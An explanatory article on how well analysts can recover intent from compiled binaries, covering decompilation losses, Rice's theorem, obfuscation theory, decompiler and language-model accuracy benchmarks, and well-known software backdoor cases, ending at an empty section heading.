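# How well human analysts can recover intent from machine-produced code that has no readable source

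## What compilation removes and what analysts try to recover

Most software reaches its users as a binary, a file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code, the text programmers read and write. A binary runs without its source, which vendors commonly keep private. Anyone without the source who needs to know what the program does, such as a security team with a suspicious file or a company that no longer has documentation for an old system, has to work backwards from the instructions, a process called reverse engineering.

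Decompilers, programs that reconstruct source-like code from a binary, date from the 1960s. According to *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), engineers built the first ones to move software from one type of computer to another. Two later products shaped current practice. Hex-Rays appeared in 2007 and made C-like text the standard output. The US National Security Agency released Ghidra in 2019, and anyone can use and modify it. A decompiler builds a plausible higher-level text from the information left in the binary, but it does not recover the original source.

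How well people can recover intent now matters for code written by AI too. AI agents, which are AI models that use tools over many steps to complete a task, write much of the world's code. Human programmers have a reason to write readable code, because colleagues must maintain it. An agent's code usually has to pass tests, which it can do without helpful variable names, so nothing forces it to stay readable. A reviewer who receives an unreadable program is in much the same position as an analyst with a binary.

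### One function in three forms

The C function below belongs to an imaginary network device. It takes a login message and the account's stored password, and returns a verdict.

```c
/* Check the password in a login message from the network. */
int check_login(const struct login_msg *msg, const char *stored)
{
    char password[MAX_PASSWORD + 1];

    memcpy(password, msg->text, msg->length);
    password[msg->length] = '\0';
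    if (strcmp(password, "svc-7731") == 0)  /* factory test: remove before release */
        return LOGIN_OK;
    return strcmp(password, stored) == 0 ? LOGIN_OK : LOGIN_FAILED;
}
```

A `login_msg` has one byte for the message type, one for the password length, and then the password. `MAX_PASSWORD` is 255. The library function `memcpy` copies bytes, and `strcmp` returns zero if two pieces of text match. A programmer can follow all of this in under a minute and would find the second comment alarming.

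An optimizing compiler for a 64-bit PC processor turns the function into instructions like these. A listing with one machine instruction per line is called a disassembly.

```
1190:  push   rbp
1191:  mov    rbp, rsi
1194:  push   rbx
1195:  sub    rsp, 0x108
119c:  movzx  ebx, BYTE PTR [rdi+0x1]
11a0:  lea    rsi, [rdi+0x2]
11a4:  mov    rdi, rsp
11a7:  mov    rdx, rbx
11aa:  call   memcpy
11af:  mov    BYTE PTR [rsp+rbx], 0x0
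11b3:  lea    rsi, [rip+0xe4a]        # 2004: "svc-7731"
11ba:  mov    rdi, rsp
11bd:  call   strcmp
11c2:  test   eax, eax
11c4:  je     11e3
11c6:  mov    rsi, rbp
11c9:  mov    rdi, rsp
11cc:  call   strcmp
11d1:  test   eax, eax
11d3:  sete   al
11d6:  movzx  eax, al
11d9:  add    rsp, 0x108
11e0:  pop    rbx
11e1:  pop    rbp
11e2:  ret
11e3:  mov    eax, 0x1
11e8:  jmp    11d9
```

Names such as `rdi` and `rbx` refer to registers, the processor's few built-in storage slots. The line at `119c` loads the byte one place after the address in `rdi`. In the source, that byte was the length of the password, but the compiled code shows only its position relative to that address.

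A decompiler in the style of Ghidra turns the instructions back into text along these lines:

```c
bool FUN_00101190(long param_1, char *param_2)
{
  byte bVar1;
  int iVar2;
  char local_118 [264];

  bVar1 = *(byte *)(param_1 + 1);
  memcpy(local_118, (void *)(param_1 + 2), (ulong)bVar1);
  local_118[bVar1] = '\0';
  iVar2 = strcmp(local_118, "svc-7731");
  if (iVar2 != 0) {
    iVar2 = strcmp(local_118, param_2);
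    return iVar2 == 0;
  }
  return true;
}
```

This is far easier to read than the disassembly, and it behaves as the original does. But the function is short and simple, so this example makes decompilation look better than it usually is. According to *Decaf* (2026), a paper on AI-based decompilation, conventional decompilers generally produce code that is easier to understand than assembly but much harder than the original source. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) lists the usual signs of unfinished analysis in such output: placeholder types such as `undefined4`, invented names such as `uVar1`, raw memory offsets, and many `goto` statements, which make the reader jump around the code.

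### Which step removes what

Three separate operations stand between the source and the file that an analyst receives, and each removes different things.

| In the source | In the decompiler output | What removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Both comments | Nothing | Compiling |
| `LOGIN_OK`, `LOGIN_FAILED` | `true`, or the result of a comparison | Compiling |
| `struct login_msg`, with its fields `length` and `text` | `param_1 + 1`, `param_1 + 2` | Compiling; stripping removes any copy in the debugging data |
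| `msg`, `stored`, `password` | `param_1`, `param_2`, `local_118` | Compiling; stripping removes any copy in the debugging data |
| Two uses of `msg->length` | One read, into a new variable `bVar1` | Optimization |
| `check_login` | `FUN_00101190`, a name made from an address | Stripping |

Compiling accounts for most of the loss. *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues* (Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues, 2024) explains that compilers discard or simplify comments, variable names and types to make programs smaller and faster, since a processor doesn't need them. The password array appears as 264 bytes instead of 256 because the compiler reserved spare space beside it and left no trace of the boundary. Decompilers can also add things. The paper includes a seven-line function that fills in the fields of a record and returns nothing. The decompiled version refers to the fields by offsets of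 8, 16 and 24 bytes, and it returns a value that the programmer never wrote.

Optimization rearranges what is left. According to *Optimization Levels*, part of the manual for the widely used compiler GCC, a program's statements stay independent without optimization, so a programmer can halt the program between any two of them and change a variable with the expected result. With optimization, according to GCC's *Options for Debugging Your Program*, "some variables you declared may not exist at all", and some statements may run in a different place or never run.

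In the example, the compiler made only a small change, loading the length once because it could not change between its two uses. In a larger program, the compiler might have copied the whole body of `check_login` into the function that calls it, a change called inlining, which would leave no separate login check to find. Text can also change form. Dramko and colleagues give an example in which a two-character string comes back from the decompiler as the number 2685. A short fixed password converted this way would no longer appear in a list of the program's text strings, which is one of the first places an analyst looks.

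After compiling a program, the developer can choose to strip it. A compiler can store names, types and line numbers beside the instructions as debugging data, and FSFLA's *GCC gOlogy*, a report on one version of GCC, notes that producing these data should not affect the executable code. The standard tool for removing them, documented in the manual page *strip(1)*, also discards the symbol table, which includes the name `check_login`, without changing how the program runs.

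The names `memcpy` and `strcmp` survive in the example only because the program loads those two functions by name from a shared library when it runs. If the developer had built the library into the program, an analyst would first have had to work out which unnamed function compares text.

### The analyst's methods, and what stands in their way

Rugaber (1995), in *Program Comprehension*, quotes Chikofsky and Cross's standard definition of reverse engineering as the analysis of a system to identify its parts and their relations and to describe it in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. Design recovery, a more ambitious variant, looks for the designers' decisions and the reasons for them. Rugaber writes that people do this using documentation, comments, meaningful variable names and knowledge of the field the program serves. An analyst working from a stripped binary has almost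 none of these except whatever they already know about the field.

Analysts have two basic methods. Static analysis means studying a program without running it. *SoK: AI-Augmented Binary Reversing*, a 2026 review of 246 papers ("SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge), points out that static analysis can cover paths that never run during a test, though optimization and indirect jumps make its results uncertain. Dynamic analysis means running the program and observing what it does, which establishes facts about its behavior only for the inputs tested.

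The login function shows how much the choice between reading a program and running it can matter. There are about 6.6 quadrillion strings of eight printable characters, so a tester who tries passwords at random will in practice never type `svc-7731`, while a reader of the decompiled text sees it at once. In other cases, running the program can work better. *Firmalice* (Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues, 2015) mentions a smart meter that calculates its "factory access" password from its own model number. The password does not appear in the file, but someone who watches the running program can see the result of the calculation.

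The losses described so far are side effects of making programs small and fast. Obfuscation, by contrast, deliberately makes a program harder to understand without changing its behavior. The developer of the login function could store `svc-7731` in scrambled form and unscramble it just before the comparison. Packing compresses or encrypts most of the program, so the real instructions appear only in memory once it runs.

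A backdoor is a deliberately hidden function that gives someone unauthorized access or control. Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, divide every backdoor into four parts, all present in the example. The input source is the message's password field, the trigger is the comparison with `svc-7731`, the payload is the jump that skips the real check, and the privileged state is the session that the device then opens. An analyst can point to each part in the binary, but the definition also requires that the developer put the construct there intentionally and that the user does not expect it. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, likewise uses three tests: intent, consent and access. An analyst cannot establish intent or consent from the instructions alone.

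### Behavior, design and purpose

Analysts can try to recover three levels of a program's intent, which differ in difficulty: behavior (what the code does), design (how it is meant to work) and purpose (why it is there).

At the level of behavior, the function copies some bytes, puts a zero after them, and returns 1 if they match either of two strings. An analyst can establish this from the decompiler output alone and, for a function this small, be practically certain of it, although there are theoretical limits on what any general method can determine about larger programs.

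At the design level, the function parses a login message with a length byte before the password and checks that password against a stored one. None of this is visible inside `FUN_00101190`. The analyst has to find the code that calls the function and see that `param_1` arrives from the network, that `param_2` comes from an accounts file, and that a result of 1 opens a session. Familiarity with other login protocols also helps. In *The use of domain knowledge in program understanding*, Rugaber repeats Biggerstaff's thought experiment, in which someone replaces every name in a program at random and deletes the comments and indentation. Rugaber judged that understanding the result would be "difficult if not impossible". That was too pessimistic, at least for small pieces of code, since analysts of stripped binaries routinely understand such code even without the original types.

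Purpose is the level that explains why the function accepts one fixed password. According to the lost comment, the reason was a factory test that somebody forgot to remove. The compiler would have produced the same instructions if the vendor's support staff had wanted a way in or an intruder had planted the line. Even the comment would not have proved the reason, since an intruder could have written it. Thomas and Francillon note that manufacturers describe many backdoors as accidents or leftover debugging functions, and a binary seldom contains evidence to the contrary.

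A case from 2013 shows the same division. Craig Heffner, a security researcher, reverse-engineered the software of a D-Link home router and found that its web server skipped the password check for any browser that identified itself as `xmlset_roodkcableoj28840ybtide`. His reconstruction of the check, reproduced by Security Affairs, makes the behavior plain but recovers only part of the design. Heffner had worked out names for some fields of the request, but two others remain numeric offsets, `0xC` and `0xE0`, under a comment that they are "probably user/pass or session info".

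Heffner could only guess at the backdoor's purpose, and *Reverse Engineering a D-Link Backdoor* (2013) quotes his guess. He suggested that other programs on the router needed to change its settings, and that the developers may have let them in through the web server to save work. Most of the string spells "editby04882joelbackdoor" when read backwards, which supports the idea that a developer added it knowingly, but few binaries contain such a helpful clue.

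When analysts do learn more about why code was written, the evidence tends to come from outside the function. In December 2015 the network company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Rapid7's *CVE-2015-7755* (2015) describes how researchers compared an affected version with Juniper's repaired one and found a single extra call to `strcmp`. The password it checked for was `<<< %s(un='%s') = %u`, presumably chosen to look like one of the program's many debugging messages. That disguise makes it unlikely that the code was a forgotten test. Juniper's statement that the code was unauthorized also makes this unlikely, and analysts could not have learned that from the binary.

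Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also placed the programmer's intentions outside the scope of program analysis. Their tool, Firmalice, searches device software for ways around a login. A person therefore has to tell it which operations should require a login. In their example, showing video to anyone who connects is acceptable for a streaming box but not for a security camera.

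## Limits that theory sets on recovery

Better tools may narrow many of the gaps between a binary and its source. Mathematical proofs show that some gaps will remain with any tool, but each proof applies more narrowly than people often assume.

### Many sources, one binary

These two C functions have nothing to do with each other.

```c
/* Price of a crate in cents, with a 3-cent deposit on each bottle. */
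int crate_price(int contents, int bottles)
{
    return contents + 3 * bottles;
}

/* Where a pixel starts in an image, at 3 bytes per pixel. */
int pixel_offset(int row_start, int column)
{
    return row_start + 3 * column;
}
```

An optimizing compiler for a 64-bit PC processor turns either one into the same three instructions, which triple the second number, add the first and return the result.

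```
lea    eax, [rsi+rsi*2]
add    eax, edi
ret
```

Suppose that someone has a method for recovering the original source from these bytes after stripping. The method receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer, or the same spread of answers if chance plays a part. If the two sources were equally likely to begin with, no method can be right more than half the time. Bayes' rule gives the general form, where `b` is the binary and `S1` and `S2` are the sources:

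```
P(S1 | b)     P(b | S1)     P(S1)
---------  =  ---------  x  -----
P(S2 | b)     P(b | S2)     P(S2)
```

Both sources always compile to the binary `b`, so the middle fraction equals 1 and seeing the binary doesn't change the odds between them. *DIRE* (2019), a paper on naming variables in decompiled code, explains that decompilers therefore aim for text that a programmer might naturally have written.

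Guessing can still work, because some answers are often much more likely than others before any analysis begins. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021) explains that a model trained on large collections of human-written code can learn highly probable names for variables in similar contexts, though not always the names the original programmer chose. Types should in theory be easier to recover than names, because a type has to fit the layout of the data in memory.

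The rest of the program can also help an analyst choose between readings. If the caller takes the second number from an image file, the crate of bottles becomes an unlikely reading. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe in *Superset Decompilation* that the evidence that settles an ambiguity is often far from it, so their decompiler keeps competing readings until it can compare them. But whole programs can be ambiguous too, since two of them can differ in every comment and variable name and still compile to the same binary.

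This argument applies to recovering the author's words and any parts of the design and purpose that only those words recorded. It does not limit the recovery of behavior, because the competing source programs all do the same thing.

### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no general method can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it, such as accepting the password `svc-7731`.

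The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose that `halts(p, x)` always returned true if program `p` stops on input `x` and false if it runs forever. A programmer could then write a program that takes a program `p`, runs forever if `halts(p, p)` returns true, and stops otherwise. Given its own text as input, this program stops exactly when `halts` returns false, so `halts` is wrong about it.

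Now suppose that someone has a checker that always finishes and always reports correctly whether a login program accepts `svc-7731`. Take any program `M` and any input `x`, and put them in front of the `check_login` function from the imaginary network device:

```c
int login(const struct login_msg *msg, const char *stored)
{
    run(M, x);                        /* may never finish */
    return check_login(msg, stored);  /* accepts svc-7731 */
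}
```

`login` accepts `svc-7731` if `M` stops on `x`; otherwise it never returns and accepts nothing. The checker's result for `login` could therefore be used to determine whether `M` stops on `x`. This works for every `M` and `x`, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) extends this construction to every nontrivial property. If a program that never returns has the property, the proof replaces `check_login` with an example program that lacks it.

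The proof of Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must be right about every program, including versions of `login` with an arbitrary `M` inside. An analyst with one binary needs to be right only about that program, and for `check_login` a dozen lines of decompiled text make the answer plain. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". Some readers draw a more sweeping conclusion than he did, and *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* comments that "programs are completely nontransparent". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) also warns against reading the theorem as a claim about particular functions.

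The theorem also does not rule out a checker that sometimes gives no verdict, or one that flags every program it cannot clear. The second kind never passes a bad program, but it will reject some harmless ones.

Many useful questions fall outside the theorem. *A Second Step* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which one can determine by running it for seven steps. An analyst can also check whether a file contains the text `svc-7731`, or whether `login` accepts that password within a million steps. Real devices also have finite memory, and the password field in the `login` example holds at most 255 bytes. In principle a tester could try all of its roughly 10^614 possible contents, so the obstacle for a real device is the time this would take.

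The proof of Rice's theorem holds whether the checker reads C or machine instructions, so the theorem cannot explain why a binary is harder to audit than its source.

### What cryptography can hide

A developer with something to hide needs only their own program to resist analysis. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman imagined a "one-way compiler" that would turn a clear program into an incomprehensible one. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first appeared in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues asked whether an ideal version of such a compiler could exist.

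An ideal obfuscator takes any program and produces another that computes the same function and is not unreasonably larger or slower. The new program must also be a "virtual black box", meaning that whatever someone can efficiently work out from its code, they could also have worked out efficiently just by running the original on inputs of their choice. An analyst with an ideally obfuscated `check_login` would be no better off than someone typing guesses at the login prompt.

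Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. The core of the proof uses two random strings of `k` bits, α and β.

- Program C returns β if its input is α, and zeros for any other input.
- Program D takes a program as its input, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Let α and β be random k-bit strings. Program C returns β on input α and zeros on every other input. Program D takes another program as input and returns 1 if that program maps α to β, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who has both files can run D on C and get 1, even after obfuscation. If C is replaced by a program that always returns zeros, D returns 0 unless β is all zeros, which has a probability of 1 in 2^k. Having the files is therefore enough to tell which program is present. A tester who can only submit inputs will almost certainly see only zeros from either version,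 because getting any other answer would require guessing a random string. Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a single program that no obfuscator can turn into a virtual black box.

The attacker in this proof gives one program to the other as input, without understanding the code. This works because even a scrambled program is a compact description of what it computes. The result therefore gives an analyst little reason to expect that they can understand a real binary. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and note that other researchers had already found ways to obfuscate functions that return 1 for exactly one input, such as a check for a fixed password. If the vendor in the example had chosen a long random password and stored only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, an analyst could still have seen that a second password existed, but could not have recovered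 it.

The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, for programs in the form of circuits, which are networks of logic gates with fixed-size inputs. It requires that no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two circuits that have the same size and compute the same function, except with negligible probability. This mainly protects the program's design by hiding which of several equivalent methods the programmer used. Anyone can still run the program and observe its behavior.

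Indistinguishability obfuscation can hide even a password written into a program. Suppose one login check contains a long random password in plain text, and another of the same size contains only a fingerprint of it that no other password shares. Both accept exactly the same input, so an attacker should not be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. If an attack could extract the password from the first obfuscated version, it would also have to work on the second, or its success would distinguish them. But the second never contained the password, so the attacker would have reversed the fingerprint, which good cryptography prevents. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is equivalent to the best obfuscation possible.

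For years nobody knew whether indistinguishability obfuscation could be built from well-founded assumptions. Jain, Lin and Sahai gave a construction for general circuits in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020). One of the construction's assumptions fails against quantum computers, and *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) reports that no quantum-resistant construction from comparably well-founded assumptions is known.

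Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) write in *Diamond iO* that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) "remains far from practical". They estimate that their scheme makes one step at least 2^118 times faster than an earlier method did, but a different step still takes up most of the running time. According to an interview with members of the same project, Machina iO, in Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit takes more than six hours and 50 gigabytes. A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so a short table could list everything it does. The roadmap in PSE's *Machina iO* set a goal of 64 input bits, or eight characters (the length of `svc-7731`), for the third quarter of 2026.

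No one has proved that the overhead of strong obfuscation must stay as high as it is now. *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Lu, Mazor and colleagues) shows that, under a standard assumption about hard problems, an efficient scheme must add at least on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit of s gates, or about 5% for a million gates if constants are ignored. Strong obfuscation might therefore become practical one day, so analysts can't count on its overhead staying high.

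Ordinary compilers aim only for small and fast code, so they lack the protection of an indistinguishability obfuscator. Two different methods of sorting a list give the same results but usually compile to visibly different instructions, which such an obfuscator must prevent. Compiled code also tends to leave text strings and calls to shared libraries readable. Commercial obfuscators remove some of these clues, but they have no proof of security, and only experiments can establish how much they slow people down.

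### When a mistake and a planted flaw are the same bytes

Even complete knowledge of a program's behavior can leave its purpose open. In `check_login`, the password array holds 256 bytes, enough for any password whose length fits in one byte. If the array were only 64 bytes, a longer password would overwrite adjacent memory, and an attacker who chose the bytes carefully might take control of the device. A developer could make the array too small by accident or as sabotage. The compiler would produce identical bytes in either case, and even the source code would not settle which it was.

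In 2003, an intruder added two lines to a copy of the Linux source code. One contained `current->uid = 0`, which gave administrator rights to any program that made a certain unusual request. With two equals signs, it would only have checked whether the program already had those rights. Leaving out an equals sign is among the most common mistakes in C, but developers treated this one as sabotage, largely because the change had no counterpart in the project's main records. Veracode's *Static Detection of Application Backdoors* (2007) contrasts the attempt with backdoors in binaries, which often go undiscovered for years.

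Thomas and Francillon use the term deniability in their analysis of who can be held accountable for a backdoor. A saboteur who wants deniability will choose a flaw that honest programmers often produce. Companies that audit binaries have difficulty telling such flaws from mistakes. According to Stephanie in *Vulnerability or Backdoor?*, Finite State found at least one potential backdoor in 55% of the Huawei firmware images it analyzed, but had "no straightforward answer" on whether they were intentional.

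Analysts can still sometimes infer purpose. Bayes' rule applies here as well, but they now use it to compare a deliberate author with a careless one, whose chances of writing the same code may differ. The reversed message in the D-Link router is strong evidence of intent, because hardly anyone would type it by accident. An array that is too small is weak evidence, since careless developers often produce such arrays. In that case an analyst has to look beyond the code, for example at who made the change, whether it went through the usual review, and whether anyone was ready to exploit it soon afterwards.

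Repeated flaws can also be evidence of intent. If a product has five independent flaws, each three times as likely to come from a saboteur as from a careless developer, together they multiply the odds of sabotage by 3^5, or 243. But if the odds were one to 10,000 beforehand, the probability of sabotage is still only about 2%. The flaws may also not be independent. A developer who misunderstands `memcpy` will probably misuse it throughout the program, so five copies of that mistake may be little better evidence of intent than one. Five different mistakes that all give outsiders access to the same account would be much harder to explain as carelessness.

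## How accurately decompilers reconstruct programs

Rice's theorem does not rule out correctly decompiling a particular program. How often current tools succeed depends on the program and on how researchers define correctness.

### From bytes to C-like text

A decompiler works in stages, and an error at one stage carries over into the next. It first has to find the instructions, which on PC processors vary in length and have no marker showing where each one begins. The instruction at `119c` in the `check_login` listing is four bytes long, `0F B6 5F 01`. A tool that starts one byte late decodes `B6 5F` as `mov dh, 0x5f`, a valid instruction that the program never runs.

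The tool then has to find where each function begins. It looks for typical opening instructions, such as `push rbp`, and for addresses that other code calls. It can easily miss functions that the program reaches only through an address calculated at run time. *SoK*, the 2026 review of 246 papers, cites a study that found tools differ substantially in which functions they discover.

The decompiler next rebuilds control flow. It determines which instructions can follow which, then fits the result to patterns that C programmers use, such as `if` and `while`. Where no pattern fits, it has to print a `goto` or duplicate code. *DecompileBench* (2025) sorted the errors that stop decompiled code from compiling and found no control-flow errors in output from Hex-Rays, but 255 in output from angr, an open-source analysis framework that overuses `goto`.

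Variables and types are harder to recover, because compiled code contains only registers and memory offsets. *REBENCH* (Won, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a record with three fields, which Ghidra turns into three unrelated variables when debugging data are missing. A wrong type also distorts the code around it. Dramko and colleagues describe a decompiler that treats an array of four-byte integers as an array of single bytes. The decompiler adds a multiplication by 4 to preserve the program's behavior, so an analyst who corrects only the type will break the code.

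Finally, the decompiler prints its result, usually with more variables than the programmer used. Dramko and colleagues checked variables that decompiled functions write once and read once, and found that 85.9% had no counterpart in the source. These extra variables clutter the text, but mistakes in expressions can do more harm. *DecompileBench* counted 267 errors in expressions and operators for Hex-Rays and 5,601 for angr, which sometimes presents operations on individual bits as arithmetic.

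### Three scores for the same function

Suppose the imaginary network device locks an account after five failed logins. The first line below is the original function, and the other two are possible decompiler outputs.

```c
int is_locked(int failures) { return failures >= 5; }   /* original */
int FUN_00101230(int param_1) { return 4 < param_1; }   /* output A */
int is_locked(int failures) { return failures > 5; }    /* output B */
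```

The most common test of behavior is re-executability, which *Decompile-Bench* (Tan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) defines as giving the same result as the original on every input. In practice, researchers recompile the output and run a limited set of tests. Output A passes any test, because a whole number is above 4 exactly when it is at least 5. Output B is wrong only after exactly five failures, when it gives an attacker one more guess at the password. B also passes if the tests use only 0, 3 and 10 failures.

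Even a thorough set of tests checks only how a program behaves. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) points out that matching test results do not guarantee that the decompiled code reproduces the original program's internal structure. Decompiled code that sorts a list by a different method from the original would pass every test and still mislead an analyst about the design.

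Edit similarity compares the text instead. It counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the output into the original. Output B needs one change in 53 characters, for a similarity of 98%. Output A needs 31, for a similarity of about 42%, although only Output A behaves correctly.

The third kind of score measures how well a decompiler recovers names and types. Won and colleagues split each name into words and accept synonyms. In their example, the true name is `extract_trim_name` and the guess is `get_file_name`. `name` matches exactly, `get` counts as a synonym of `extract`, and `trim` has no match, so recall, the share of the true words that the guess recovers, is 2/3. They put precision, the share of the guessed words that are right, at 1, which gives a combined F1 score of 2 × 1 × 2/3 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.8. This is generous because it ignores the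 wrong word `file`, which would lead an analyst who trusted the guess to expect the function to fetch a file's name. Counting `file` as an error would lower both precision and F1 to 2/3.

For types, Won and colleagues require an exact match, because even signed and unsigned integers behave differently when they overflow. In one small program, a model got four of five types right and scored 0.8. Both outputs above have the right types, but only B has the right names, so B also scores higher than A on this measure.

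Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter standard in *Decomperson*, "perfect decompilation", which requires the output to compile to exactly the same instructions as the original. This check needs no test inputs and would expose the error in B. A would normally pass it, even with uninformative names.

### Misleading code and awkward code

A single score doesn't show what kinds of errors a decompiler makes, so Dramko and colleagues compared decompiled functions with their source by hand and labeled the differences. They drew 200 functions at random from open-source C projects decompiled with Hex-Rays. They developed their labels on half of these and applied them to the other half and to ten larger functions. To check that the labels were not specific to Hex-Rays, they decompiled 25 functions with three open-source decompilers, Ghidra, angr and RetDec.

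The resulting classification has 15 main categories and 52 labels in all. It rests on two questions about each difference:

- Does it change what the function does? If so, it is a correctness issue, and the code is misleading.
- If not, would C programmers commonly write it that way? If they would, the difference is harmless, like swapping the two branches of an `if`. Otherwise it is a readability issue, and the code is merely unidiomatic.

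One of their examples of unidiomatic code is a short `while` loop that steps through a list until it finds an object. Hex-Rays printed it as a `for` loop with an empty body that reads each next item from `i + 64`. An analyst can work out what this means, but it takes longer.

Applying the labels takes some judgment. Other researchers who applied them agreed well on which lines had problems, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Average agreement on individual labels was only 0.58, and it was lower for rare ones. The classification includes wrong names and types, but the team did not mark them in the examples because they would have obscured the other problems.

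All four decompilers produced plenty of unidiomatic code for the 25 functions, but they differed much more in how often their output was misleading. The team found 2 expressions that were not equivalent to the source in Ghidra's output, 9 in Hex-Rays's, 28 in RetDec's and 52 in angr's. The sample is too small for a reliable ranking, but some of the errors would matter a great deal in an audit. RetDec tended to replace some expressions, especially text strings, with the constant 0. If it did this to `check_login`, the decompiled code would no longer contain `svc-7731`.

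Many readability issues can be fixed mechanically once someone supplies the correct types. Misleading code is harder to repair because the decompiled text no longer matches the program's behavior. Dramko and colleagues would not generally expect a predictive model to fix it either, which is a problem for AI tools that use only a decompiler's output and not the machine instructions.

### How often the output is wrong

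One way to test correctness at scale is to recompile the decompiler's output and compare the result with the original program. But much of the output doesn't compile. According to *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues found that 30–50% of Hex-Rays output recompiled, compared with less than 6% for other decompilers. The developers of *dewolf* (2022), a research decompiler, ran original and recompiled functions on the same inputs. They found errors in type recovery and number conversion that they would otherwise have missed, but could test only a small subset of the functions.

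The tool D-Helix replaces test inputs with symbols and compares the resulting models of the original and decompiled programs. *DeCompCert* (2026) reports that D-Helix flagged 4,515 incorrect functions among 93,000 outputs from Ghidra and angr, or about 5%. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* reports that the work also uncovered 17 previously unknown decompiler bugs. A decompiler with a 5% error rate can be very useful, but the errors are still a concern for an auditor, because about 50 functions in a 1,000-function program would be decompiled incorrectly with nothing to mark them.

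Conventional decompilers do far worse on other tests. *ALT4Decompile* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that 27% of Hex-Rays outputs passed all tests on a set of short programming exercises. On ExeBench, which uses functions from real projects, only 3.7% did. These figures count every output that fails to compile as a failure, even if a person could easily read it. On the exercises, 30% of Hex-Rays outputs compiled, so nine in ten of those passed.

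ExeBench also leaves out information that an analyst would have. It supplies a function's instructions without the constants the function reads or the code that calls it (*ExeBench-FHD*, 2026), so a decompiler may be unable to determine the order of the parameters. The 3.7% is therefore a poor guide to how often Hex-Rays would mislead an analyst who has the whole binary.

*DeCompCert* returns a reconstruction only if a checker that has been mathematically proven correct accepts it. It works on programs compiled for one family of processors by CompCert, a compiler that has also been proven correct. It certifies the behavior of one possible source, which may not be the original.

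Java programs are easier to decompile because their compiled form keeps more information. Dramko and colleagues found few problems in 25 Java functions. But decompilers still make errors. *Java Decompiler Diversity and its Application to Meta-decompilation* (2020) uses the term "deceptive decompilation" for valid code that behaves differently from the original. In that study, Jode, the least reliable decompiler, produced 83 cases, and Fernflower produced the fewest, 13.

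### Language models as decompilers

Language models can write C directly from disassembly, or tidy up the output of a conventional decompiler. Tan and colleagues tested both conventional tools and models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems they translated from Python and compiled at four optimization levels. They also took LLM4Decompile, a small open model trained for decompilation, and trained it further on their own collection of binaries and source code. R2I, a readability index, automatically scores the structure of the code.

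| Decompiler | Passed all tests | R2I (out of 100) | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 13.6% | 37.9 | 18.5% |
| Hex-Rays | 18.2% | 43.7 | 21.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.4% | 61.7 | 36.1% |
| LLM4Decompile | 16.2% | 74.4 | 38.3% |
| LLM4Decompile with further training | 20.9% | 77.5 | 46.2% |

The models' output looked much more like source code than Hex-Rays' did, but it was correct about as often. Readability can even improve while correctness falls. When Tan and colleagues trained LLM4Decompile on an unfiltered version of their data, its readability and similarity scores rose slightly on the programming problems, but the share of outputs that passed the tests fell from 16.2% to 15.9% on HumanEval and from 20.5% to 18.2% on a second set. They attribute this to hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but incorrect code.

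Conventional decompilers also make mistakes, but more predictable ones. Dramko and colleagues quote a reverse engineer who said that Hex-Rays "is only wrong in specific ways", which an analyst can learn to look out for. A model's error can take any form and may read as smoothly as the rest of its output.

Wang and colleagues tested LLM4Decompile on a function with three nested loops that remove certain characters from a text and sort the rest. LLM4Decompile returned only two loops and merged two separate variables into one. They therefore built ALT4Decompile, which works out the loops from the instructions before a model writes any code. Its output passed all tests for 58.7% of the binaries in their version of HumanEval, compared with 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model they tried.

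The success rate fell sharply on harder code. ALT4Decompile's rate was 80.5% on HumanEval binaries compiled without optimization and 48.2% on those compiled at the highest optimization level. It averaged 20.3% on code obfuscated by flattening each function's control flow into one large loop, and 26.4% on the real functions in ExeBench.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Ghidra, for example, passed 13.6% of the HumanEval tests in one study and 26.7% in the other. The general-purpose models in both are also well out of date. *ExeBench-FHD* tested a newer model, GPT 6 Sol, and restored information missing from the benchmark. Among functions that read stored data, this raised the share that passed by up to 26.5%, so better inputs can make a large difference. Most of these benchmarks give a model one function at a time, whereas the later tests let AI agents explore a whole binary.

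A decompiler can also score higher while preserving less of the program's original design. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* notes that models which refine decompiled code replace a project's own record types and helper functions. The replacements may compile more easily, but an analyst needs the originals to learn how the developers organized their program.

### Recovering names and types

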